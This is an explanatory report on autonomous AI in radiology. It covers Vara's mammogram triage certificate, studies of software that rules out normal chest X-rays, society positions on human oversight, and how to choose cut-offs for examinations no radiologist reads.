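On 2 September 2026, Vara announced European certification for what it calls autonomous triage. The certificate lets the software report screening mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. A monitoring system is meant to return a site to full human reading if performance moves outside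 set limits.

Compared with the trials, the certificate allows the least human reading.

| | Examinations the AI rates low risk | Other examinations |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one of them with AI in the AI group | The same |
| MASAI | One radiologist with AI | Two radiologists with AI |
| AITIC's AI strategy | Nobody | Two radiologists with AI |
| Vara's certificate | Nobody | At least one radiologist |

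The Next Web correctly objects that PRAIM, which Vara presents as the foundation for the certificate, tested supported double reading, not autonomous reporting. The table suggests a further gap, since a programme could also use a single reader for the remaining examinations. The PRAIM calculation about unread examinations is relevant evidence, but it assumes that radiologists would read the other mammograms as they did in the study. They might become more alert if every case is a possible cancer, or tire faster without easy cases. The Next Web also says that Vara's figure of 461,818 women is missing from the PRAIM paper, but the paper gives it as the number analysed.

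Vara also credits seven years of monitoring its software in routine use. That monitoring could provide some of the missing evidence, but records from sites where radiologists read every exam can't show what happens when AI replaces some of that reading. In an earlier announcement, Vara credited PRAIM with making possible another certificate, for using its AI as an independent second reader, but PRAIM did not test that arrangement either.

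AITIC tested Transpara in a form of autonomous triage, but ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the product's European certificate nor its FDA clearance covers such use. A hospital can't combine one product's trial results with another product's certificate to justify autonomous use, because the two products may miss different cancers.

As of early December 2026, no screening programme appears to have adopted Vara's autonomous triage. Adoption depends on national guidelines, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes. Germany's binding screening guideline, for example, is built around two independent readers. Vara doesn't expect programmes to switch straight away.

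If a programme stops using radiologists to read low-risk mammograms, it will need to replace the other checks they make. A radiologist who reads a normal mammogram also notices if the image is blurred or part of the breast is missing. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the AITIC researchers call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before radiologists stop reading low-risk examinations.

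### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

Chest X-rays are a harder test for AI than screening mammograms because they can show dozens of different problems, and most hospital chest X-rays show at least one. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a Lunit product on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted the X-rays into five groups, from normal to critical. Only 479 were normal, while 501 showed urgent findings and 19 showed critical ones.

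The product scores each X-ray for ten kinds of abnormality. The researchers counted an X-ray as normal if all ten scores were below a cut-off, and compared a cautious cut-off with the manufacturer's default.

| X-rays the AI called normal | Cautious setting | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| Relevant but not urgent | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent | 4 | 28 |
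| Critical | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 314 | 753 |
| Share of chest X-ray reading saved | 15% | 36% |

At the cautious setting, the AI called 60 abnormal X-rays normal. Most of these errors were harmless, such as overlooking an old medical device. Of the four urgent cases, one was a mass near the root of the lung, confirmed by a later CT. The product may have missed it because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. Another turned out to be a harmless lymph node that earlier scans had shown. The AI missed none of the 19 critical cases, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

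The default setting saves far more work than the cautious one, but it leaves urgent findings unread at a much higher rate. The cautious setting leaves one urgent finding unread for every 79 X-rays it removes from human reading. Moving to the default removes another 439 X-rays and leaves another 24 urgent findings unread, or one for every 18 additional X-rays removed. The manufacturer designed the default to find abnormalities, not to clear normal X-rays, and the product was not authorised to report normal X-rays by itself. A hospital that treated "nothing found" as "normal" would be making the same mistake as the night staff in the earlier head CT example.

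Results look better where most patients are healthy. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested qXR on 522 X-rays requested by family doctors and outpatient clinics in an English hospital trust. About 88% were normal. The AI classified 348 as normal, two of them wrongly. One of the two patients had a normal CT afterwards, but the other had lung cancer. A newer version of the software detected the cancer on the same X-ray. Five of the seven authors work for the manufacturer.

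With a sample this small, the share of abnormal X-rays among those called normal could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%. But relying on human readers also carries risk, because delays can postpone a cancer diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues note that NHS hospitals report only about a quarter of chest X-rays on the day of the test, and that many take weeks.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, only two of them prospective. It concludes that AI is ready to sort normal chest X-rays without radiologists, although it rates the certainty of its own evidence as low. Its average for the share of X-rays that AI could handle alone, 42%, is too high. For the Dutch study, for instance, it uses 53%, the share of *normal* X-rays that the AI recognised, but the AI called only 19% of all X-rays normal. A large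 share can also mean that the AI is missing abnormalities. In one Indian study, software classified 99.8% of about a million X-rays as normal and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

Vasilev also led the largest prospective study in the review, which covered preventive screening in Moscow. Of 575,549 X-rays, the AI classified 315,491 as normal, and 290 of these were abnormal, or about one in 1,100. The review lists no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays that the AI flagged, which is hard to believe of any detector and may reflect how the study defined an abnormal result. The Moscow team reported a 43.7% cut in costs over five months. It also proposed having two AI products analyse each X-ray, with the final decision favouring the patient. The team expects this to preserve most of the saving, but both products could still overlook the same faint nodule.

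### ChestLink

Oxipit, which also makes the software that checks signed reports, had European certification for AI reporting without a radiologist before Vara did. It announced in 2022 that its product ChestLink had become a class IIb device for reporting normal chest X-rays this way.

The best-known test of ChestLink is a Danish study of 1,529 hospital X-rays, which Vasilev and colleagues include in their review. ChestLink detected 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), whereas the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. Its detection rate was high partly because it classified few X-rays as normal. It recognised only 120 of 429 normal X-rays and sent the rest to radiologists. Hospitals like those in the study would therefore save about one reading in 12. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink called normal, ten were abnormal, or one in 13. This proportion is high, even though ChestLink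 missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, because 72% of the X-rays in the study were abnormal.

The Danish study used old X-rays, and results are hard to find from hospitals that have let ChestLink issue reports without a radiologist's review. Four years after ChestLink was certified, the evidence for its safety in routine use still comes mainly from tests in which radiologists had read every image.

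### From screening to emergency imaging

Disease is much more common in emergency patients than in screening, so an examination left unread is more likely to show disease. Suppose a product sorted head CTs as well as Transpara sorted mammograms in Córdoba, where it placed 4.4% of the known cancers and 64% of the women without a known cancer in the unread group. In 1,000 head CTs with 100 bleeds, about 581 would go unread, and about four of those would contain a bleed. That is one in 133, compared with one in 1,800 in Córdoba. The risk also rose when Kumar and colleagues recalculated their results for a population in which only 25% of chest X-rays are normal, as might happen in an emergency department. About one in nine of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal would then be abnormal, instead of one in 174.

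Accuracy may also be lower in sicker patients. Vasilev and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 96.2% in studies of hospital patients and 99.9% in the general population. The 99.9% estimate depends heavily on the Moscow study, because the other two general-population studies had sensitivities of 97.2% and 66.7%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that accuracy is lower in hospital patients, but it gives no reason to assume that screening results will apply to them.

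MASAI is even harder to apply to emergency scans. It replaced two readers with one for most women, but an emergency head CT usually has only one radiologist, and MASAI never tested leaving scans with no human reader. AITIC did test this on paper, but only for a single disease. A head CT without a bleed may show a stroke, a fracture or a tumour, and a bleed detector that correctly reports "no bleed" would leave all of these unread.

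The harm from a miss also develops faster in emergency care than in screening. A woman whose cancer is missed at screening may have another mammogram in two years, while a patient with a missed bleed may have only hours. But the emergency patient has symptoms and a doctor who is looking for their cause, and who may order another scan if the patient gets worse. A woman with no symptoms and a normal screening letter doesn't have this protection. How much it helps the emergency patient depends on whether the doctor remains suspicious after reading a normal report.

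AI as an extra check seems easier to transfer, because it removes no human reading. It may be more useful in an emergency department, where there is usually no second reader. In the Stockholm study by Järlevi and colleagues, Aidoc's product flagged 17 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed among 3,902 head CTs. At its specificity of 99%, it would also have raised about 37 false alarms. If the department had used it only to check signed reports, radiologists would have had to look again at about 54 scans, nearly a third of which would have contained a missed bleed. In the Dutch chest X-ray study by Topff and colleagues, the equivalent share was less than one in 100. But that study analysed X-rays long after they were first read, whereas an emergency department would need someone on duty to act on each flag within minutes.

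## Choose the level of human oversight

The trials removed such different amounts of human reading that a department can't use them to decide how closely to supervise its own product. Professional societies have published advice on this, though some of it is stricter than the evidence supports.

### What the professional societies recommend

In 2020 the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) urged the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations. In Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the societies' chairs, Howard Fleishon and Bruce Haffty, say that published research suggested algorithms often did poorly across varied groups of patients. They add that scanners and protocols differed widely, and that nobody could reliably ensure that an algorithm kept working over time. They wanted AI that replaces physicians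 to be as safe and effective as those physicians, including at using the patient's context and noticing secondary findings.

They did favour one autonomous use, in which software would look for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans done for another reason and send the result to the patient's care team. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings are easily missed in their reports. An error here would probably do less harm than wrongly reporting a scan as normal, because a radiologist still reads the scan for its original purpose.

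The American College of Radiology (ACR) has since built some of the oversight that the letter found missing, such as its performance registry. In December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme covering how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, which will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). But the ACR still expects a doctor to be in charge. In its February 2026 letter on the Harrison.ai petition, it describes the intended role of detection and diagnosis software as adding to expert judgement, not replacing it. Its practice parameter defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could do the same work without the AI. Autonomous reporting fits this definition badly, because no physician is using the software when it issues a result.

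RSNA doesn't appear to have published a separate position on autonomy since 2020, but it is one of the five societies that issued the 2024 joint statement. In that statement, Brady and colleagues ask regulators to distinguish clearly between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to require more evidence and a longer record of real use for each increase in autonomy. They suspect that even declaring an image normal will need human co-supervision for some time.

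Under the statement's conditions for autonomy, the software should meet strict performance standards, and staff should know how it fails, be able to trace what it has done, and have a simple way to switch it off. Brady and colleagues don't name any task that already meets these conditions. Monitoring reveals a problem only after errors have built up, so they also suggest earlier warnings, such as checking whether a scan resembles the training data or comparing the outputs of several models.

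The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR), another of the five societies, takes a firmer position. RANZCR's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) advocates a human in the loop for autonomous AI, by which it means systems that work with limited human intervention. RANZCR (2024) adds that professionals must stay involved in decisions however advanced the AI becomes, because even a small mistake can have serious consequences when doctors diagnose or treat cancer. The college's president, John Slavotinek, who also co-wrote the joint statement, gives a further reason in Oncology News Australia's *RANZCR*: humans and machines process information differently. This is a reason to use both, since they may make different mistakes, but it also makes the software's mistakes harder for a radiologist to predict.

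Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, claims that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion piece by an AI company executive who disagrees with him.

### Is a human in the loop always safer?

A radiologist can use the patient's history, notice findings that the software wasn't built to detect, and stop an error before it reaches the patient. This review usually makes care safer, but not always, because it can introduce new errors.

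In the earlier group of 100 bleeds, the radiologist found five that the software had missed but dismissed five of its correct alarms, so the total detected did not change. With one more such dismissal, the two together would have detected fewer bleeds than the software alone. A department that counted only the five extra bleeds would wrongly think the radiologist's check had improved detection. The check may still be worthwhile, because at 10% prevalence the software also raises 90 false alarms, and the radiologist may remove most of them.

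Checking also takes time. If a radiologist must confirm a bleed alert before anyone can act on it, and the only radiologist on duty is busy for 40 minutes, every patient with a correct alert waits 40 minutes.

In some departments there is hardly any human check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The radiologist who has 18 seconds to approve each drafted report is in this position. Gaube and colleagues add that people struggle to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting the AI's output quickly.

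None of this means that removing the radiologist would be safer. The English screening readers found only 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but the AI alone would have found none of them. A department with a weak check should usually try to improve it first, for example by giving radiologists more time.

### Does accurate AI still need people?

As software becomes more accurate, each human reading prevents fewer errors. This is the best reason for letting radiologists read fewer scans, and the Córdoba trial supports it for low-risk mammograms. However, it doesn't justify leaving the software unsupervised.

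An accuracy figure covers only the findings in the test, not the secondary findings that Fleishon and Haffty mention. A software fault can also affect every patient at once. In the invented hospital, ten radiologists share 200 bleeds a year equally. If one radiologist's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% for a month, the hospital misses about 0.3 extra bleeds. If software reads every scan alone and its sensitivity falls equally for a month, the hospital misses about 3.3 extra bleeds. Brady and colleagues repeat a 2019 warning that widespread autonomous AI could increase the risk of such systemic errors.

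High accuracy can justify having people monitor the system as a whole instead of reading each case (human on the loop). Even then, it does not justify removing people entirely (human out of the loop), because nobody would notice if the system's accuracy fell.

### Give the AI and the radiologist different work

In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, propose separating the roles of AI and radiologists. They argue that the usual arrangement, in which both interpret the same images together, leads to automation bias and to its opposite, automation neglect, in which radiologists ignore correct advice (Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes the passage). The table shows their three models, with examples from RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles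 Between AI and Humans* (2025).

| Model | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI does the opening steps, such as summarising the health record, and the radiologist interprets the images | A trauma centre uses AI to review chest X-rays overnight |
| Doctor first | The radiologist starts the diagnosis, and AI helps with the report and follow-up advice | The same centre switches to this when teaching residents |
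| Case allocation | AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest | Screening software clears normal results and passes on abnormal ones |

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising approach. It is also the riskiest, because the software has to identify which cases it can handle, and no radiologist sees the ones it gets wrong. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* requires every borderline examination to go to an expert. The review also describes interviews with 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. Some of them imagined a more cautious version in which AI would send abnormal X-rays to senior radiologists and normal ones to junior radiologists for checking, so a human would still read every patient's X-ray.

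Separating the roles of AI and radiologist doesn't remove automation bias in the AI-first model either. If the AI's summary of the health record leaves out an earlier cancer, it could mislead the radiologist before they open the images. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and to publish the results.

### Autonomy scales

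Other proposals grade radiology AI the way engineers grade self-driving cars. Bergui and Stecco, in *Standardizing disclosure of artificial intelligence in radiology reports*, suggest printing a level from 0 to 5 at the foot of each report.

| Level | How the report is made |
|---|---|
| 0 | The radiologist writes it without AI |
| 1 | Software checks grammar or inserts standard phrases |
| 2 | AI expands the radiologist's notes into full text, and the radiologist reviews it |
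| 3 | AI drafts the whole report from the images, and the radiologist validates it |
| 4 | AI finalises routine reports, such as normal mammograms, and radiologists audit some of them |
| 5 | AI handles the whole process under radiologists' general supervision |

The scale gives readers of a report a quick idea of who wrote it, but it is less useful for choosing an oversight level because one number doesn't show who can intervene and when. For example, a head CT report might be at level 0 even though triage software had moved the scan up the list without anyone's approval.

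Two hospitals at level 4 could also oversee their AI very differently. Suppose one audits 5% of its AI reports every afternoon, and the radiologist on duty can withdraw a report before the patient receives it. The other audits 5% once a year, and only the vendor can stop the software. A fault that affects many reports might last a day in the first hospital and a year in the second.

Gaube and colleagues' template for describing oversight covers the system's autonomy, as well as who monitors it, what information they get, and whether they have the authority, skill and time to act. In their head CT example, a radiologist can override a single result, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, and a governance committee can restrict the AI to certain patients. When they applied the template to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a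 risk that each would leave the job to the other. A radiology department can avoid this by naming one person for each power, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

### Questions for choosing a level

No society offers a ready-made procedure, but a department can work through an ordered list of questions based on the concerns of the societies and researchers.

| Question | Who raises it | If the answer is unfavourable |
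|---|---|---|
| How severe is an error, and can anyone reverse the harm? | Brady and colleagues | Demand stronger answers to the other questions |
| Can a clinician verify the output from the image in the time available? | Brady and colleagues | Allow more time, or don't count approval as a safeguard |
| Does the product match current practice locally? | Fleishon and Haffty, in Ridley | Keep the human reading |
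| Does the human check add correct decisions? | Rajpurkar and Topol, in RSNA's account | Improve the check, or give people a different task |
| Will a later step catch a miss in time? | Brady and colleagues | Have someone read each examination before the result goes out |
| Can staff notice a failure and reverse it? | Gaube and colleagues | Don't let the AI act alone |
| Does the law allow it? | ACR | Choose another level |

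Severity comes first because it determines how much evidence the other answers need. The legal question comes last because an arrangement can be legal and still unsafe. But a clear legal prohibition rules an arrangement out, so it makes sense to check for one early.

Some AI outputs are almost impossible to verify from an image. A radiologist can judge a box around a bright patch in seconds, but a score for a patient's risk of future disease may have nothing visible to compare it with, so having a radiologist sign off on such a score adds little safety. ACR (2025) told the FDA that radiologists can't easily validate some quantitative results in daily practice, and that confirming a risk score may require following patients over time.

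A high rate of agreement between radiologists and AI doesn't show that human review improves decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have either learned that the AI was reliable or stopped checking its results carefully.

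Whether the fall in rejections from 30 to 12 per 100 alarms was an improvement depends on how many alarms were false. If 10 were false, radiologists who rejected 30 were dismissing at least 20 real clots, and the fall to 12 was an improvement. If 25 were false, radiologists who rejected 12 were accepting at least 13 false alarms. A department needs the true diagnoses to know which happened.

The next table gives the level of oversight that each answer supports for three tasks. These judgements are based on the evidence so far, and a department with different test results might reach different ones.

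| Question | Moving a head CT up the list | Drafting a chest X-ray report | Declaring a mammogram normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | On the loop, if every scan has a maximum wait | In the loop | In the loop |
| Verification | On the loop: checking the order means reading the scan | In the loop, with enough time | In the loop: a reading takes under a minute |
| Local performance | On the loop, after a successful local test | In the loop | In the loop until a local test shows a match |
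| Value of the human check | On the loop: approving each move adds little | In the loop, if radiologists correct enough errors | On the loop: thousands of readings per extra cancer |
| Later step | On the loop: a radiologist reads every scan | In the loop: other doctors may rely on the text | In the loop: the next screening may be two years away |
| Noticing and reversing failure | On the loop | In the loop | In the loop until staff can detect misses sooner |
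| Law | On the loop, for an authorised product | In the loop, within a US research study | On the loop in Europe with the right certificate; in the loop in the US |

If the answers for a task conflict, the department should start with the closest oversight that any answer supports, provided people have the time and skill to carry it out.

### Bleed triage

The answers all support having a human on the loop for the reordering. Requiring a radiologist to approve each move might keep the invented hospital's 180 false alarms a year from jumping the queue, but it would also delay the 180 patients with correctly flagged bleeds. The diagnosis still needs a human in the loop.

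This arrangement works only if a radiologist reads every scan on time. If some patients would otherwise go home before their scans are read, the department needs a radiologist to read unflagged scans at night or a doctor to keep those patients in hospital. If the local test shows poor sensitivity, the department would do better to choose another product than to add supervision. At the sensitivity of product A in Stockholm, for example, about 77 of the hospital's 200 bleeds would get no alert.

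Failures are fairly easy to notice here. Every scan gets a signed report, so staff can count the reported bleeds that the software didn't flag. If the number rises, they can switch the software off and return to the ordinary queue.

### Drafted chest X-ray reports

Every answer in the risk assessment supports keeping a human in the loop. A missed lung cancer or collapsed lung can cause lasting harm, and the doctor who requested the X-ray may see only the text of the report. A radiologist has to read the whole X-ray to find what an AI draft leaves out, so this level of oversight does little without a rule on reading time.

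The doctor-first model is a safer way to start. The radiologist reads the X-ray and dictates short notes, and the AI turns them into a report. On Bergui and Stecco's scale, this is level 2 instead of level 3. The AI can still drop a "no" or swap left and right, but the radiologist has already looked for disease and can compare the text with their own notes. However, this model saves less time, and the AI won't point out anything the radiologist overlooked.

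A department could move to full drafts once the FDA has authorised a product and a local test shows that radiologists correct enough of its errors. In the earlier invented example, they had to correct 76% of errors to do at least as well as when they wrote reports themselves. If they corrected fewer, the department could keep the doctor-first arrangement or have the AI compare its findings with the signed report (a parallel loop).

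Even excellent AI drafts wouldn't justify issuing normal reports without a radiologist reading the images. That would be a different task, called rule-out, and the department would have to answer all the questions again for it.

### Rule-out of normal mammograms

Human readings of low-risk mammograms add few correct decisions, and European law allows at least one product to report them without a human reader. But a missed cancer can become incurable before the next screening, and years may pass before anyone learns that the software missed it.

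Auditing a sample of unread examinations won't reveal misses quickly. At the Córdoba rate of about one known cancer in 1,800 unread examinations, an audit of 500 would have a 76% chance of containing no cancer. If the software began missing twice as many, that chance would still be 58%.

A small programme could probably restore human reading at short notice. Córdoba's AI strategy saved more than 1,700 readings a month, which is only about 19 hours of work at PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per reading. A national programme that had cut its staff because of AI might need years to replace them.

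For most programmes, the evidence currently supports using one human reader with AI for low-risk mammograms, as in MASAI. Where the law permits, a programme that can't find enough readers could reasonably run a closely monitored study of rule-out, where AI clears low-risk mammograms without a human reader. Interval cancer results from women whose mammograms no human read would change this judgement most. To adopt rule-out, a programme would also need evidence for its own product, automatic image-quality checks and, in the United States, a change in the mammography rules.

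### Where there is no radiologist

Fleishon and Haffty's standard compares AI with the physicians it would replace. That comparison doesn't work in a clinic without a radiologist, where the alternative may be a reading by a general doctor, a long wait, or no reading at all.

In an invented example, a rural clinic takes 1,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 50 show serious disease. The clinic's general doctor finds 30 of the 50. Software with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 45 of them, along with 95 healthy patients. The software misses five patients with serious disease, while the doctor misses 20. This is a large benefit if the clinic can help the patients the software flags. If the nearest CT scanner is a day's journey away, the 95 false alarms are a serious burden.

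The clinic should first ask whether a radiologist elsewhere could read all 1,000 X-rays over the internet, which would take 50 hours a year at three minutes each. If that is impossible, reading only the 140 flagged X-rays would take seven hours and remove many of the false alarms. The general doctor should keep looking at every image, since some of the five misses may be obvious to someone who has examined the patient.

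Under the ACR's definition, this doctor might not count as a qualified user, because they may be unable to interpret the X-rays well without the AI. The rule makes sense in a hospital with radiologists, but in the clinic it could deprive patients of the best reading available. Caution is still warranted, because a small clinic is the least able to test the software or notice when it fails. Brady and colleagues also worry that relying on AI could affect how much health systems spend on training and keeping specialists, so a temporary arrangement might become permanent. A regional hospital could take over the testing and monitoring, and the health authority could set a date for reviewing the arrangement.

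### What patients want and what to tell them

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) summarises earlier research suggesting that some patients resist medical AI because they believe it performs worse than people, that nobody can hold it accountable, and that it won't take account of their individual needs. Keeping a doctor involved may address some of these concerns, but it creates a new difficulty when the doctor and the AI disagree.

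Madanay and colleagues asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung screening scan had shown a small nodule. Each participant read one of four versions of the result, then chose between another scan in six months and immediate further testing.

| Advice in the result | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose testing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 37% |
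| Radiologist: test now; AI: wait | 4.63 | 64% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: test now | 4.01 | 52% |

Participants trusted the radiologist less only when the radiologist disagreed with the AI by recommending less testing. In that group, 52% chose immediate testing, compared with 37% when no AI was involved. They may have been sensibly cautious, since they couldn't know who was right. But if real patients react similarly, radiologists who correctly dismiss false alarms will face pressure to order unnecessary scans. The experiment used an imaginary result and took place in spring 2024, so real patients today may respond differently.

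Brady and colleagues think patients should know when AI is in use, and Texas law already requires practitioners to tell them if it contributes to a diagnosis. This doesn't require a hospital to send patients every mark the AI makes. If a report mentions that the radiologist and the AI disagreed, it should explain the disagreement in terms a patient can follow, for example: "The software marked this spot as suspicious. It has not changed since 2022, and the radiologist considers it harmless." Madanay and colleagues call for research into which explanations work.

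Bergui and Stecco suggest a footer such as "Level 2: draft from key findings, radiologist-approved". Another doctor might find this useful, but most patients wouldn't know what level 2 means. If software alone cleared a woman's mammogram, her results letter should say so plainly: "Software assessed your mammogram as normal. No radiologist has looked at it." The letter should also tell her to see a doctor about any new lump without waiting for her next screening.

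A woman might then ask for a radiologist to read her mammogram. If radiologists in a programme left 20,000 mammograms a year unread and one woman in ten asked for a reading, the 2,000 extra readings would take about 22 hours a year at the reading speed in PRAIM. Most programmes could therefore probably offer every woman the choice.

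## Set the cut-off for examinations no radiologist reads

When a programme lets software clear some mammograms on its own, the software gives every examination a risk score, and nobody reads those that score at or below a cut-off the programme chooses. Raising the cut-off reduces radiologists' work but leaves more examinations with cancer unread. The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested only one cut-off, so its results can't show the effect of a higher or lower one.

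*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of cut-offs on 114,229 past screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. The mammograms included 864 cancers (0.76%), of which radiologists had recalled 716 and missed 148. The risk scores came from Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's chance of having breast cancer within a year.

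### Three false omission rates

The ordinary false omission rate, which Bernstein and colleagues call the gross rate, counts every cancer among the unread examinations. It overstates the harm of not reading them, because radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway. The net rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had recalled when they read every examination.

The adjusted rate also gives credit for an improvement in the examinations that radiologists still read, called the retained examinations. With fewer mammograms to read, and cancer in a larger share of them, radiologists might find some cancers they used to miss. If *s* is the share of those cancers that they now find, the three rates are:

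- gross rate = cancers among unread examinations ÷ unread examinations
- net rate = unread cancers that radiologists had recalled ÷ unread examinations
- adjusted rate = (unread cancers that radiologists had recalled − *s* × retained cancers they had missed) ÷ unread examinations

At a cut-off of 0.20, 85,220 examinations (75%) go unread, and 223 of them contain cancer. The gross rate is 223/85,220, or 0.26%. Radiologists had recalled 141 of the 223, so the net rate is 141/85,220, or 0.17%. They had missed 66 cancers in the examinations they still read. If they now find 30% of those, the net loss is 141 − 0.3 × 66, or about 121 cancers, and the adjusted rate is 0.14%.

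At a cut-off of 0.05, 41,127 examinations (36%) go unread. They contain 49 cancers (0.12% of the unread examinations), 30 of which (0.07%) radiologists had recalled. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers in the examinations that would still be read, and finding 30% of those would add about 39. The formula gives a net gain of about nine cancers (39 minus 30), which Bernstein and colleagues round to a net loss of zero.

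The adjusted rate can fall below zero, so it isn't a probability. It also offsets cancers in one group of women against cancers in another. Even if the total is zero, 30 women lose a recall they would have had before, while 30 others gain one.

### The assumed 30%

The claim that a cut-off of 0.05 adds no missed cancers depends on the value of *s*.

| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Net loss at 0.05 | Net loss at 0.20 |
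|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 141 |
| 10% | 17 | 134 |
| 23% | 0 | 126 |
| 30% | 9 gained | 121 |
| All | 99 gained | 75 |

Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% as an illustration and say the true figure is unknown. At a cut-off of 0.05, radiologists have to find 23% of the cancers they used to miss to break even. Because 30 lost cancers is a small count, a similar group of women might have had between 20 and 43, which would put the break-even share between 16% and 33%. At a cut-off of 0.20, no improvement in reading could make up for the loss.

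The 30% figure is open to doubt. Radiologists tend to flag more images when disease is more common, but at a cut-off of 0.05, the share of examinations with cancer rises only from one in 132 to one in 90, which a radiologist might not notice. At 0.20 it rises to one in 45, so any improvement would probably be larger, and Bernstein and colleagues expect the figure to vary with the cut-off. The Córdoba trial can't provide the figure, because its radiologists also had the AI's marks to help them.

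Radiologists who become more suspicious will also recall more healthy women. They had made 6,732 false recalls among the examinations they would still read at a cut-off of 0.05. A 36% increase in that number would cancel out all the false recalls avoided by leaving the other examinations unread.

Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the effect in a study where radiologists read the same examinations without AI and then with AI at different cut-offs. Only one retained examination in 567 contains a cancer that radiologists had missed, so a study with 50 such cancers at their natural frequency would need about 28,000 mammograms. Adding cancers would make the study shorter but less realistic.

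Assuming that radiologists' reading won't improve may be too pessimistic. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, consider it unlikely that radiologists would keep the same threshold for recall once software had removed the low-risk examinations. But radiologists' reading could also get worse. Until someone has measured the effect, it seems safest to choose the cut-off by the net rate, without counting on any improvement.

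The counts come from one model applied to old examinations at one site. Mirai used only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones too, so a newer product might miss fewer cancers. But the study counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, so a European programme that screens every two years would also need to count those that appear in the second year.

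### Why two equally accurate products can differ

The net loss also depends on whether the AI misses the same cancers as radiologists do. Mastrianni and colleagues prove, for several common statistical models, that rule-out works better when the AI and the radiologist agree more about patients with disease and less about healthy ones. If both would miss the same cancer, leaving the examination unread does not add a missed cancer. If the AI clears a healthy woman whom the radiologist would have recalled, she avoids a false alarm.

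The San Francisco data show both effects. At a cut-off of 0.20, 223 cancers would have gone unread. Radiologists had found 83% of all cancers, so they would have recalled about 185 of these 223 if their errors had been unrelated to Mirai's, but they had recalled only 141. Agreement between Mirai and the radiologists about healthy women reduced the number of false recalls that would have been avoided from about 6,880 to 5,803.

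A department therefore can't calculate the net loss from a product's sensitivity and specificity alone. It needs both the AI's score and the radiologist's decision for each examination. When radiologists tend to miss the same findings as the AI, they are worse at catching its errors, but the department also loses less when they stop reading.

### Weigh missed cancers against false recalls

A false recall can lead to extra imaging and biopsies. It can also cause anxiety that lasts up to three years, according to evidence cited in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*. Women who have had a false recall are also less likely to return for screening.

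Some missed cancers do more harm than others. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study led from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which the cancers that AI missed were often small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers considered low-risk AI results trustworthy for yearly screening. This is less reassuring where women are screened every two or three years, because a small cancer has longer to grow.

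The table shows the estimated effects of different cut-offs in San Francisco, assuming no improvement in reading. The last column shows how many false recalls would have been avoided for each recalled cancer lost.

| Cut-off | Unread examinations | Recalled cancers lost | False recalls avoided | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 2 | 593 | 297 |
| 0.03 | 24,046 (21%) | 11 | 1,345 | 122 |
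| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 30 | 2,444 | 81 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 75 | 4,109 | 55 |
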